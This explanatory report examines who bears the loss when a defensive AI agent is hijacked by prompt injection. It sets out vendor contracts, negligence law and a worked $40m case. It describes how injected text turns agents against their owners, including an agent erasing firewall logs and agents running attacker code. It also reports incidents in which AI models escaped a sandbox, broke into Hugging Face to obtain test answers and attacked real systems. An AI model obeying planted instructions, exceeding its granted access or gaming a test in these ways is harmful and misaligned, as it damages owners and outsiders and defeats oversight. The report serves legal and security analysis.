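# Who bears the loss when a defensive AI agent is hijacked into attacking its owner

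## How a defensive agent is turned against its owner, and who might pay

A defensive agent is an AI system that acts on its own to protect the organisation running it. It might scan code for security flaws, install fixes, or cut an infected machine off from the rest of a network. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer agents that review code in this way. Their results help explain the demand. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, its model Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, all missed by decades of expert review.

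To defend its owner's systems, an agent needs wide access to them, and an outsider who takes control of the agent gains that access too. The resulting loss can be many times what the agent cost. It may stay with the owner, meaning the organisation that runs the agent on its own systems (laws often say "deployer"). The owner may also be able to shift some of it to the vendor that sold the agent, under the contract or the law of negligence and product liability, or to an insurer, under a policy on cyber incidents. Most of those rules and contracts took shape before anyone sold such agents, so how they apply is often open to argument.

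### What the agent can reach

An agent is built around a large language model, the same kind of system that runs a chatbot. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, lists what surrounds the model in an agent: external tools, outside data, memory, planning workflows, and the privileges that let the agent act on other systems. With those privileges, an agent that goes wrong can change a firewall rather than just produce bad text, as a chatbot would.

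The main weakness here is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish them. An outsider can therefore place instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a piece of software, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. If it does, the outsider has hijacked the agent, meaning taken control of what it does without the owner's consent. The outsider needs no password and may never log in to anything, because the agent does all the damage using permissions that the owner granted.

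Security engineers call it a "confused deputy" problem when a party with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act on its behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an agent that handles purchasing, whose owner has given it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. In another of their examples, which is closer to a defensive agent, an agent that installs security patches has write access to every company device. When someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, it does both.

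The size of the loss depends far more on these permissions than on how clever the injection is. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that an injection that does little inside an isolated agent with few tools could expose data or change systems if the agent can reach the whole filesystem and stored passwords. The Forum also discusses the "lethal trifecta", engineers' name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. One proposed safeguard is never to give a single agent all three. That safeguard is aimed at data theft, but sabotage requires less. An injection can make an agent delete its owner's backups even if the agent can't communicate with the outside world, as long as it reads the hostile text and has permission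 to delete them.

A defensive agent is designed both to read suspect material and to act on important systems, often faster than a person could. This makes the standard official advice hard to apply. The six agencies recommend that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and that they use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An owner who followed this literally would not run a defensive agent on production systems.

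### The July 2026 demonstration

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a demonstration of the problem by two of its scientists, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf. They planted instructions in a third-party software library, then gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the routine defensive task of reviewing the library's security. Each agent ran in a mode where the software itself approves commands it classifies as safe and stops for a human only when it detects a risk. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*, the researchers tested three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With all four, the agent could end up running the attacker's program on the user's machine without a warning or a request for approval.

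This was a proof of concept and no company lost anything, but two details are relevant to who would be responsible for a real loss. The products ran as installed, so the owner would have made no configuration error other than using the self-approving mode. The same planted material also worked unchanged on every model, so it is hard to attribute the result to a mistake in one company's product.

Milanov and Khlaaf concluded that the flaw comes from the design of language models and that no model update will remove it. The AI Now Institute therefore advises against using AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data while able to run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, which rules out most of the uses vendors sell defensive agents for.

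Other engineers accept the diagnosis but dispute the remedy. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agreed that training cannot cure the problem. Mahammadli added that the more advanced models sometimes detected an inconsistency in the planted material and went ahead anyway, but blamed a common set-up in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and accesses sensitive systems, with only an automated safety check as a safeguard. On this view, defensive agents remain usable if those powers are separated. The disagreement affects liability. A vendor who sells a defensive agent is selling a known and permanent weakness if every model has the flaw. But if the set-up is at fault, much depends on who chose it, and that may well be the owner.

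The two researchers had informed both companies, though the finding fell outside their policies for reporting security flaws. Neither company answered ITPro's request for comment. A month later Anthropic published what amounts to a partial reply. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in the self-approving mode, including Sonnet 5, which the AI Now researchers had hijacked. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode, about 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. OpenAI had by then released a newer version of that mode, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the figure.

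That is real progress, but it doesn't show that a defensive agent is safe from hijacking. Trajectory Labs tested both products through a browser integration, while the agent in the July demonstration was inspecting a software library. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero successes in 720 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and the result is weaker evidence than it would be from 720 separate scenarios, because the attempts repeated the same 72. The Decoder reported that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts got through to Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. An attacker can try many companies, so a rate of that order is enough if the prize is large.

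Simon Willison (2026), an independent software engineer and longtime writer on prompt injection, asked for more outside confirmation of Anthropic's result and doubted that any version of the mode could stop certain attacks through malicious software packages. Later in August, Willison (2026) shared a researcher's report of an attack on the same mode that worked 80% of the time, though the attack isn't classic prompt injection, according to an update to the post.

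The evidence that having a human approve each command is an effective precaution is poor. In a study that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the automated check, and they did worse as a session went on. The AI Now Institute also distrusts tired human reviewers, but it concludes that agents should be kept away from such work, while Anthropic concludes that the approval should be automated. Anthropic states that its check does not eliminate risk, however, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An owner who lets Claude Code make such changes unattended is going against the supplier's published advice.

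It may also matter who switched the mode on. In July, Claude Code users had to choose it themselves. From 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans, though large corporate customers still had to opt in. In October, the company said it would email those customers' administrators before changing their default as well. With each such change, the vendor makes a choice that an injured owner would previously have made.

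### Hijackings, accidents and failures

Production can stop and data can be lost in much the same way whether or not there was an attack, but the cause matters a great deal legally. When an outsider hijacks an agent, there is a wrongdoer, and the event at least resembles the cyber-attacks that insurers and courts already know.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Two disclosures in July 2026 gave the clearest examples so far. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) reported that models being tested on their hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to one internal research model, and calls the incident evidence that capable agents can now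 "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

The second disclosure, nine days later, was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, they did have it, and they attacked real systems during an exercise about fictional ones. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside machines.

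If the two episodes had led to claims, the arguments would have differed. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, so a claimant would probably look first at how the company trained and contained them. Anthropic's models went through a connection that people had left open, and Anthropic itself considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had connected it on purpose. A connection left open doesn't explain that case. The incidents show that agents can do such things, but they are weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would, because the models in all of these tests ran with fewer safeguards than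 customers get. In light of the incidents, the legal commentator Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, asked firms that use agents, "Does your cyber-policy cover activity your own systems started?"

In the remaining kind of event, a security product fails without an attack or any choice by an agent. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, for example, a faulty update to security software crashed millions of computers. This kind of event is the most familiar, since sellers and buyers have long argued over bad products.

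An owner may struggle to prove which of these happened. A hijacked agent acts under its own trusted identity, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this makes audit logs look legitimate and delays detection. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third. If insurance cover or a legal claim depends on proving that an outsider was involved, an owner with few records could lose for lack of evidence.

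### Who might pay

The owner bears the loss first. Part of it is first-party loss, which covers the owner's lost income and the cost of restoring its systems. The rest is third-party loss, which is the compensation the owner owes to outsiders harmed by the incident, such as customers or people whose data leaked. Those outsiders may also try to claim directly from the agent's maker.

The vendor's contract with the owner usually limits the vendor's liability. The agent may run on an AI model from a separate company, the model provider, and the owner may have no contract with that company, even if its model followed the attacker's instructions. When one company is both vendor and model provider, as Anthropic is with Claude Code, the owner has a single counterparty.

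An insurer pays the losses its policy covers and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused them, a right called subrogation. Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which matter most when many policyholders have losses at once. The July demonstration suggests how that could happen, since the same planted material worked on products from two competing vendors.

Hardly anyone would dispute that the attacker is liable. Breaking into a company's systems is a crime in most countries, and the victim can normally sue for the damage. But the victim has to find the attacker first. Text hidden in a public software library need not carry its author's real name, and the owner's logs record the attack as coming from its own agent. Even an identified attacker may live where no court will enforce the judgment, work for a state that claims immunity, or lack the money to pay. The insurer's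 right of subrogation is worth little against such an attacker. So the dispute is among the remaining parties, none of whom wanted the attack and each of whom can say that another could have prevented it.

Each of their arguments has some merit. The Frontier Model Forum treats security as a shared responsibility. Model developers can train models to resist injection. The companies that build agents into products can isolate them, restrict their privileges and keep logs. Users decide how much to entrust to the agent, and the more they allow, the more damage it could do. This is a fair account of who controls what, but the Forum represents model developers, who benefit from spreading responsibility widely. Its account also doesn't settle how to divide the loss among these parties.

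### A worked case

The following invented case has fixed figures so that each rule can be applied to the same loss. A manufacturer pays a vendor $600,000 a year for a defensive agent. An attacker hijacks the agent by prompt injection. The agent shuts down the manufacturer's production systems and deletes the backups, causing a $40m loss.

| Part of the loss | Kind | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | First-party | $24m |
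| Restoring systems and data | First-party | $8m |
| Owed to harmed outsiders | Third-party | $8m |
| Total | | $40m |

The manufacturer's contract with the vendor has a liability cap, the most one party can owe the other. The cap is twelve months' fees, or $600,000, which is 1.5% of the loss. The manufacturer also has a cyber insurance policy with a limit of $25m for all losses together. The manufacturer pays the first $1m of any loss itself, an amount called the retention.

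The manufacturer bears $14.4m of the $40m loss if the insurer pays its full limit and the vendor pays up to its cap, and all of it if neither pays. The manufacturer could bear less than $14.4m only if a legal rule overrode the cap, or gave the manufacturer or the harmed outsiders a claim against someone else.

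## What vendor contracts say about a hijacked agent

To recover money from the vendor, the manufacturer in the worked case has to start with the contract. A buyer that hasn't negotiated gets the vendor's standard terms, which reduce a claim in several steps. The liability cap is one of the later steps, and the earlier ones may already have removed much of the $40m.

The published terms of four companies show how this works: Anthropic, OpenAI, and the security software companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose products now include AI assistants.

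### What the vendor promises

To claim for breach of contract, the manufacturer must show that the vendor broke a promise, usually a warranty (a promise about how the product will perform). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contains almost no promise the manufacturer could use. The company supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate or error-free.

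The other three companies promise roughly that the product will match its documentation. OpenAI did so in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, the main contract for business customers. CrowdStrike warrants that its product will operate without "Error", which it defines as a reproducible failure to perform substantially as documented. Prompt injection fits that definition badly, because an attack on a language model may work once and then fail the next ten times, so the owner may be unable to reproduce it. And if the documentation warns of prompt injection, an agent hijacked this way has arguably performed as documented.

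Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) also excludes from its warranty any failure that results from misuse of the product by anyone other than the company or its designee, and a hijacking could well count as such misuse. The OpenAI agreement comes closest to describing the attack, because it disclaims responsibility for third-party content, including "security failures" that such content causes. Instructions hidden in a third-party software library fit that description almost exactly.

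Both security companies also decline to guarantee that their products will catch every threat. An owner could reply that missing an attack is different from carrying one out. But CrowdStrike also warns customers not to use its products where a failure could cause severe injury or property damage. A manufacturer that lets an agent control heavy machinery may be going against that warning.

Even if the manufacturer proved a breach of warranty, it would recover little. The only remedy CrowdStrike offers is to fix the error or work around it, or else to end the licence and refund prepaid fees for the unused period. If the hijacking came halfway through a year paid for in advance, the refund would be $300,000. To recover as much as the $600,000 cap, the manufacturer would need another basis for its claim, such as negligence or the breach of a different promise.

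### Who answers for the agent's actions

The vendor will also argue that the contract made the manufacturer responsible for what the agent did. The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. Customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give "dots and related agentic features", and they are responsible for the actions these features take. They must also oversee the features in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing actions. These terms prevail if they conflict with the customer's main agreement.

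An owner could dispute whether the clause covers a Codex security review, because OpenAI doesn't define the features it applies to and its separate clause on Codex deals only with software licences. The owner could also argue that the clause refers to "actions they take and content they share on your behalf", whereas a hijacked agent acts on the attacker's behalf. OpenAI could answer that "on your behalf" applies only to sharing content. It could also answer that the customer's duty of oversight is the same whoever is behind the action, which would be hard to rebut.

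Anthropic and CrowdStrike rely on broader clauses that could apply to any software. Anthropic makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, and CrowdStrike makes them liable for all actions under their user accounts. Anthropic's customers must also evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose, and whether a person should review them, before using them. That works for a chatbot, whose user reads the answer first, but an agent that approves its own commands uses the output before anyone can evaluate it. Anthropic has made self-approval the default on several plans.

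In its datasheet for Charlotte AI, its AI security assistant, CrowdStrike emphasises that users define what the product automates, when and under what conditions. That supports a vendor's argument that the owner chose the agent's powers. CrowdStrike also promises "No surprises, no loss of control" in the datasheet, and an owner whose agent was hijacked would want to cite that. It probably wouldn't help much, because the standard terms supersede other communications between the parties, and the warranty refers to technical documentation rather than marketing material.

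A contract can also record the customer's consent for each device. BT, the British telecoms company, sells a managed version of CrowdStrike's software in which it can automatically quarantine a compromised machine. The customer signs a policy document stating where BT may act automatically, and BT disclaims responsibility for the impact on devices the customer did not exempt. The vendor in the worked case could use a similar document to show that the manufacturer had agreed to let the agent shut down those specific machines.

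### How $40m becomes $600,000

All four companies exclude liability for consequential loss, meaning loss that follows indirectly from a failure. The manufacturer's largest loss, $24m of income, is also the one most likely to fall under this exclusion.

Anthropic and OpenAI name lost profits as an example of indirect loss, so an owner could argue that income lost as the immediate result of a shutdown is direct and therefore recoverable. CrowdStrike lists lost profits and lost revenue separately from consequential damages, which makes that argument much weaker. The owner also might not be able to recover the $8m for restoring systems and data, because Anthropic, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all mention lost data in their exclusions. The vendor would say that this includes the cost of recreating the deleted backups. The parties could also argue over whether the $8m owed to outsiders is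 a direct or indirect loss.

If the manufacturer wins the arguments about restoration and outsiders and loses only the one about income, it has a claim for $16m, which the cap cuts to $600,000.

After the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, Elizabeth Burgin Waller, a lawyer at Woods Rogers, told Business Insider that such a cap meant customers on the standard terms could expect no more than a refund (reposted as *CrowdStrike's Terms*, 2024). The table applies each company's cap to the worked case, assuming the manufacturer has paid for one year.

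| Company | Cap | Cap in the worked case | Exceptions to the cap | Clause on agents or accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | $600,000 | Indemnities | Customer evaluates outputs and is responsible for all account activity |
| OpenAI | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | $600,000 | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, customer's payments | Customer is responsible for agents' access, oversight and actions |
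| CrowdStrike | Fees for the product over its subscription term | $600,000 | Intellectual property claims, customer's payments | Customer is liable for all actions under its accounts |
| Palo Alto Networks | $1m or the amount paid for the product, whichever is greater | $1m | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fraud, death or injury, breach of use restrictions, indemnities, customer's payments | Customer keeps accounts and credentials secure; AI copilots have a supplemental licence |

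The cap can depend on how each company measures fees. CrowdStrike counts fees for the whole subscription term, so a three-year contract at the same annual price would give a cap of $1.8m, or 4.5% of the loss. Anthropic and OpenAI count what the customer has already paid, so if the manufacturer paid monthly and the attack came after its first payment, the cap would be $50,000.

The cap falls to little or nothing for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for a beta or preview service to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services. A company that gives a preview agent access to its production systems therefore bears nearly all the risk itself.

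### What lifts the cap

The exceptions matter most to an owner with a large loss. Under the OpenAI agreement, neither the cap nor the exclusion of consequential loss applies in cases of gross negligence. This means carelessness so serious that many legal systems won't let a contract excuse it. If the manufacturer proved gross negligence, the contract would no longer prevent it from recovering the full $40m. According to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive that tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. The exceptions to the cap that ConductAtlas quotes are unchanged.

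Palo Alto Networks also makes an exception to its liability cap for gross negligence, but the separate clause excluding indirect loss has no such exception. On the wording alone, a manufacturer that proved gross negligence could still lose its $24m claim for lost income, leaving at most $16m to recover.

OpenAI's contract lets the customer claim consequential loss if OpenAI breaches its own security commitments, an exception that seems to fit a hijacking. The cap still applies, so the manufacturer could claim its lost income but would receive no more than $600,000. It would also have to show that a model's failure to resist an injection breached those commitments, which concern the security of OpenAI's service.

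The liability caps in Anthropic's and CrowdStrike's standard terms make no exception for gross negligence. The caps apply only as far as the law permits, so a claimant alleging gross negligence would have to argue that the law overrides them, as Delta Air Lines has tried to do against CrowdStrike. Anthropic and OpenAI require many of their customers to arbitrate, so those customers could not make that argument in court. If the first disputes over hijacked agents are arbitrated, other owners may learn little from them.

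### Indemnities and breach warranties

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, usually by defending them against an outsider's claim and paying any damages. AI companies advertise these promises, which are often exempt from the liability cap, but all four companies limit theirs to intellectual property claims. If the agent's output copied someone's code and the copyright holder sued the manufacturer, the vendor would step in. The indemnities don't help in the worked case because nobody there alleges copying.

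Even if the vendor had given a broader indemnity, covering claims arising from a security failure with no cap, the manufacturer could recover at most the $8m it owes to outsiders. Such an indemnity covers only outsiders' claims, and the other $32m of the $40m loss is the manufacturer's own.

The customer also gives indemnities, which could make a hijacking more expensive. Anthropic requires customers to defend it against outsiders' claims related to their inputs, meaning whatever they submit to the service. When an agent reads a poisoned file and passes it to the model, Anthropic could argue that the file is an input. If the manufacturer's own customers then sued Anthropic rather than the manufacturer, Anthropic could try to recover its losses from the manufacturer, with no cap on the amount. The manufacturer could respond that it never knowingly submitted the attacker's text. The indemnity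 also doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct or breach of the agreement, but ordinary negligence is not one of the exceptions.

Secureagentics, a newsletter on the security of AI agents, describes this indemnity as covering claims that arise from customers' use of outputs. The published clause is narrower: it covers claims about inputs and other data that the customer provides, and about uses that violate Anthropic's policies or restrictions.

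Some security vendors also offer a breach warranty, under which they agree to pay the customer if an attacker gets past the product. Like a small insurance policy, it can pay out even when the ordinary warranty would provide only a refund. CrowdStrike's standard terms refer to one for Falcon Complete, its managed service, but a customer has it only if both sides sign a separate agreement.

Whether a hijacking would qualify depends on how the warranty defines a breach. A definition based on an intruder's unauthorised access fits poorly, since a hijacked agent uses access that its owner granted. A definition based on malicious software also fits poorly if the agent did all the damage with ordinary administrative commands. The manufacturer in the worked case would want a warranty that expressly covers misuse of the vendor's own product, but it has no breach warranty.

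### What larger buyers can negotiate

Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate the standard terms. CrowdStrike's standard terms apply only if the customer has no other valid agreement for its products. Customers negotiating technology contracts often ask for a separate, higher liability cap for security failures, which lawyers call a super-cap. If the manufacturer had secured a super-cap of five times its annual fees, the vendor would owe up to $3m, or 7.5% of the loss.

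The definition of a security failure may then matter more than the multiple. CrowdStrike's standard terms define a "Security Breach" as unauthorised access to, or acquisition of, data stored on CrowdStrike's own systems. That definition suits a vendor that holds customers' data. A super-cap that used it would not help the manufacturer, because the agent deleted backups on the manufacturer's systems. The buyer would also have to negotiate an exception to the ban on recovering consequential loss, or the higher cap would not cover its lost income.

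Public bodies can press for assurance that a supplier is able to pay a claim. One UK government contract for CrowdStrike's services, published on the government's Contracts Finder procurement portal, requires the supplier to carry professional indemnity insurance of at least £1m per claim and keep it for six years after the contract ends. This makes it easier to collect on a successful claim but doesn't by itself raise the liability cap.

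### The vendor's claim against the model provider

A vendor that pays the manufacturer $600,000 may want to recover it from the company whose model followed the attacker's instructions. If that company is Anthropic, the vendor is bound by the Anthropic terms above, which expressly allow businesses to build products on its models. Those terms provide the service "as is", exclude consequential loss and cap liability at twelve months' fees.

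For a single hijacking, the main difficulty may be how little Anthropic promised about the model's behavior, rather than the cap. The cap depends on the vendor's total payments to Anthropic across all its customers, so a vendor that spends $2m a year on the model could fit a $600,000 claim under it. The cap matters more when many customers suffer losses at once. If the same injection struck 100 customers on identical contracts, the vendor could owe them $60m, while its own claim against Anthropic would still be capped at $2m.

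A vendor may also get Anthropic's models through cloud platforms run by Amazon or Google, and Anthropic disclaims responsibility for those platforms. The vendor then has to work out which company's service failed before it knows which contract applies.

The manufacturer might sue the model provider instead of the vendor, since it never agreed to the provider's liability cap. Under the 2025 agreement, a business that built an application on OpenAI's models had to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to that application by outsiders such as the manufacturer, and the agreement's liability cap did not apply to this indemnity. A vendor that thought it had limited its liability to $600,000 could therefore have to reimburse OpenAI for a successful $40m claim.

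This may help explain why Palo Alto Networks' liability cap and exclusion of indirect loss also protect its suppliers. A customer that accepts those terms agrees to limit its claims against companies it may never have heard of, possibly including the model provider. Whether a supplier that didn't sign the contract can enforce the limit depends on the governing law.

### The argument over caps

Vendors can make a reasonable case for capping their liability. Anthropic has customers agree that the limits form "an essential basis of the bargain". In the worked case, the loss is nearly 67 times the annual fee. If the vendor bore losses like this in full, and attackers hijacked 1.5% of its customers' agents each year, the claims would consume its entire revenue. It could charge more, but it would struggle to set the right price for each customer. The manufacturer can judge much better than the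 vendor what a day of lost production costs and whether it has a spare copy of its data.

The manufacturer could also have prevented some of the loss by denying the agent permission to delete backups, or by keeping a copy that the agent couldn't reach. A vendor with unlimited liability would have to pay for the results of those decisions even though only the manufacturer could make them.

Buyers answer that the vendor knowingly sold a product with a weakness that the buyer can't fix. An AI agent can mistake outside material for instructions, which weakens the Secureagentics newsletter's comparison of an agent to a hammer, whose manufacturer owes nothing to a customer who hits their own thumb. The newsletter also describes a chief executive who assumed that the company could seek compensation from the model provider if an agent went wrong. Buyers who believe this haven't knowingly accepted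 the risk in return for a lower price, regardless of what they signed.

The vendors' point about control is also weaker for defensive agents than for most software, because an agent with too few permissions stops being useful. The case for some cap is still strong, because few companies could sell a $600,000 product while accepting unlimited liability for customers' losses. It is harder to justify setting the cap at one year's fees. Palo Alto Networks accepts liability of up to $1m even when the customer has paid far less, so a vendor can evidently offer more than a refund and stay in business.

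## Negligence claims and the limits of the contract

A negligence claim is the manufacturer's most obvious way around the contract, because a vendor that promised almost nothing can still owe its customer reasonable care under the general law. To win, the manufacturer must prove that the vendor owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates this kind of loss. The vendor has a serious argument against each element, and even if the claim succeeds, the liability cap may still limit the damages.

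### What a careful vendor would have done

The manufacturer would argue that the vendor owes it a duty of care because the vendor's agent has access to its systems. Delta Air Lines (2024) made a similar argument when it sued CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage. It said that it had relied on CrowdStrike for critical security and that CrowdStrike's access to its systems could cause "a system-wide meltdown if mishandled". A vendor whose agent can stop production and delete backups has at least as much power over its customer. The vendor would reply that it has this power only because of the contract, so the contract should determine what it owes.

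Breach is harder to prove, because the law requires reasonable care rather than a perfect product. If outsiders can hijack every language model, a company isn't careless just because it sells one. The manufacturer has a better argument that the vendor was careless in what it built around the model, for example if it let the same agent read untrusted text and delete backups with no separate check.

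American courts sometimes weigh such arguments with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a lock on backups would cut the chance of the $40m loss from 0.5% a year to 0.1%. The lock would be worth 0.4% of $40m, or $160,000 a year. A vendor that left it out to save $20,000 would look careless, while one that rejected a $500,000 redesign would not. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, so the lawyers would probably argue about what competitors did. A claimant would want comparative tests like those that Anthropic commissioned in August 2026.

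### The attacker's part in the loss

The vendor will argue that the attacker caused the loss. An outsider's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm, and American lawyers then call the crime a superseding cause. But it generally doesn't break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its locks broken can't escape liability for a burglary by arguing that the burglar caused the loss.

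This answer is strong against a security vendor, which sells protection against attackers. Engineers have used the term "prompt injection" since 2022, and the AI Now Institute published a working attack on four models in July 2026. The vendor could still argue that it foresaw injection in general but not the particular attack that hit the manufacturer. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on liability for harm done by agents, Yao (2026) takes seriously the view that courts should ask only whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test helps show that someone owed a duty, but points out that it doesn't help divide fault among several parties.

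Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared AI models that had hacked other companies during tests to a tiger in an unlocked cage, though he doubted that the comparison fully held. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that he expects accountability to depend on what the developers knew and what guardrails they had. In a hijacking, an outsider sets off the attack, but it still matters what the developer knew about the agent's safeguards.

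A vendor that loses the argument about causation may still not owe the full damages. Georgia lets a jury assign part of the fault to a criminal who isn't in court, and the defendant doesn't pay that part. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in 2012, in a case about a motel guest attacked by unknown assailants. If a jury put 30% of the blame for the hijacking on the attacker, the manufacturer would in practice bear that 30% itself.

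### Fault on both sides

Public knowledge of prompt injection counts against both the vendor and the owner. A vendor that knew its agent could treat outside text as instructions had reason to restrict the agent's default powers, to warn buyers, and to act when researchers published an attack. If a vendor received a warning like the one the AI Now researchers gave Anthropic and OpenAI and changed nothing, a customer that then lost $40m to the same technique could plausibly allege gross negligence.

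But the manufacturer could have read the same research and the official advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. It went against that advice if it gave an agent unattended control of production and permission to delete every backup. A single copy of the data that the agent could not access might have avoided much of the $8m restoration cost and shortened the shutdown.

Most US states reduce a claimant's damages by its share of the fault. In Georgia, a claimant that bears 50% or more of the fault recovers nothing, and a few states bar recovery if the claimant was even slightly careless. The split of fault between vendor and owner would probably depend on who chose the agent's settings. A vendor that let the agent approve its own actions by default has a weaker case for blaming the owner than one that shipped that setting switched off with a clear warning. The warning would help the vendor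 less if its sales staff had promised protection that needs no supervision.

A court could reasonably hold both the vendor and the owner responsible in a case like this one, because the attack would have succeeded mainly because of the vendor's carelessness and cost $40m mainly because of the owner's.

### Loss that is only financial

Many US states have an economic loss rule, which leaves purely financial loss between contracting parties to their contract. Without it, a customer that had accepted a $600,000 liability cap could avoid the cap by describing the same failure as negligence. According to the law firm Clark Hill's *Colorado Supreme Court Rules There Is No Exception to the Economic Loss Rule*, a party that suffers only economic loss from a breach of contract can't sue in tort (for a civil wrong such as negligence) unless the other side also breached a duty independent of the contract.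 Colorado applies the rule even to wilful and wanton conduct.

California's rule is similar. The state's Supreme Court held in *Rattagan* that parties generally can't use tort law to recover for breach of a contractual duty, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The court allows an exception if the defendant broke a duty independent of the contract and caused harm to people or property that the parties had not reasonably contemplated when they signed. A vendor could argue that both sides contemplate damage to the customer's systems when they sign a contract for a security product.

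Most of the manufacturer's loss is financial, so the economic loss rule threatens the whole claim. The manufacturer's best response may be that the agent damaged property. A furnace ruined by a sudden shutdown would clearly count as property damage, but the worked case includes nothing like that. The manufacturer would have to argue that its deleted data is property, and American courts have reached different conclusions on that question.

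### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike is the closest test so far of how these rules apply when a defensive product harms its owner. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that made Falcon try to read memory it was not allowed to access. According to Delta's complaint, the certified version of the software defined 20 data fields, and CrowdStrike had added a 21st.

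About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and many crashed again when staff restarted them. Delta's chief executive said the airline had to reboot 40,000 servers by hand. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, compared with roughly 1,500 at United, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *One year after travel meltdown, Delta-CrowdStrike dispute far from over* (2025). Delta puts its loss at $550m in lost revenue and extra costs, less $50m saved on fuel.

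Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and breach of contract, among other claims. Under the Georgia test that Delta relied on, a company is grossly negligent if it fails to use even the slight care that inattentive people of common sense would use. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had released the update to all its customers at once with no way to reverse it, and that testing it on a single computer would have exposed the fault. The update also reached customers, including Delta, that had not enabled automatic updates. After the outage, CrowdStrike accepted in a technical report that it should have released the update in stages.

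CrowdStrike denied gross negligence but relied mainly on the contract in its defence. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, had already told Delta that CrowdStrike's liability should be under $10m, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That is less than 2% of Delta's claimed loss, close to the 1.5% that the cap allows in the worked case. In its motion to dismiss, CrowdStrike also argued that Georgia's economic loss rule "specifically precludes" Delta's attempt to recover in tort, NBC Philadelphia reported.

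CrowdStrike also blamed Delta for the size of the loss. Carlinsky told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that CrowdStrike accepted it had brought down the system, but that Delta had "vastly underinvested in its critical infrastructure". Delta's chief executive called CrowdStrike's claims "100% false".

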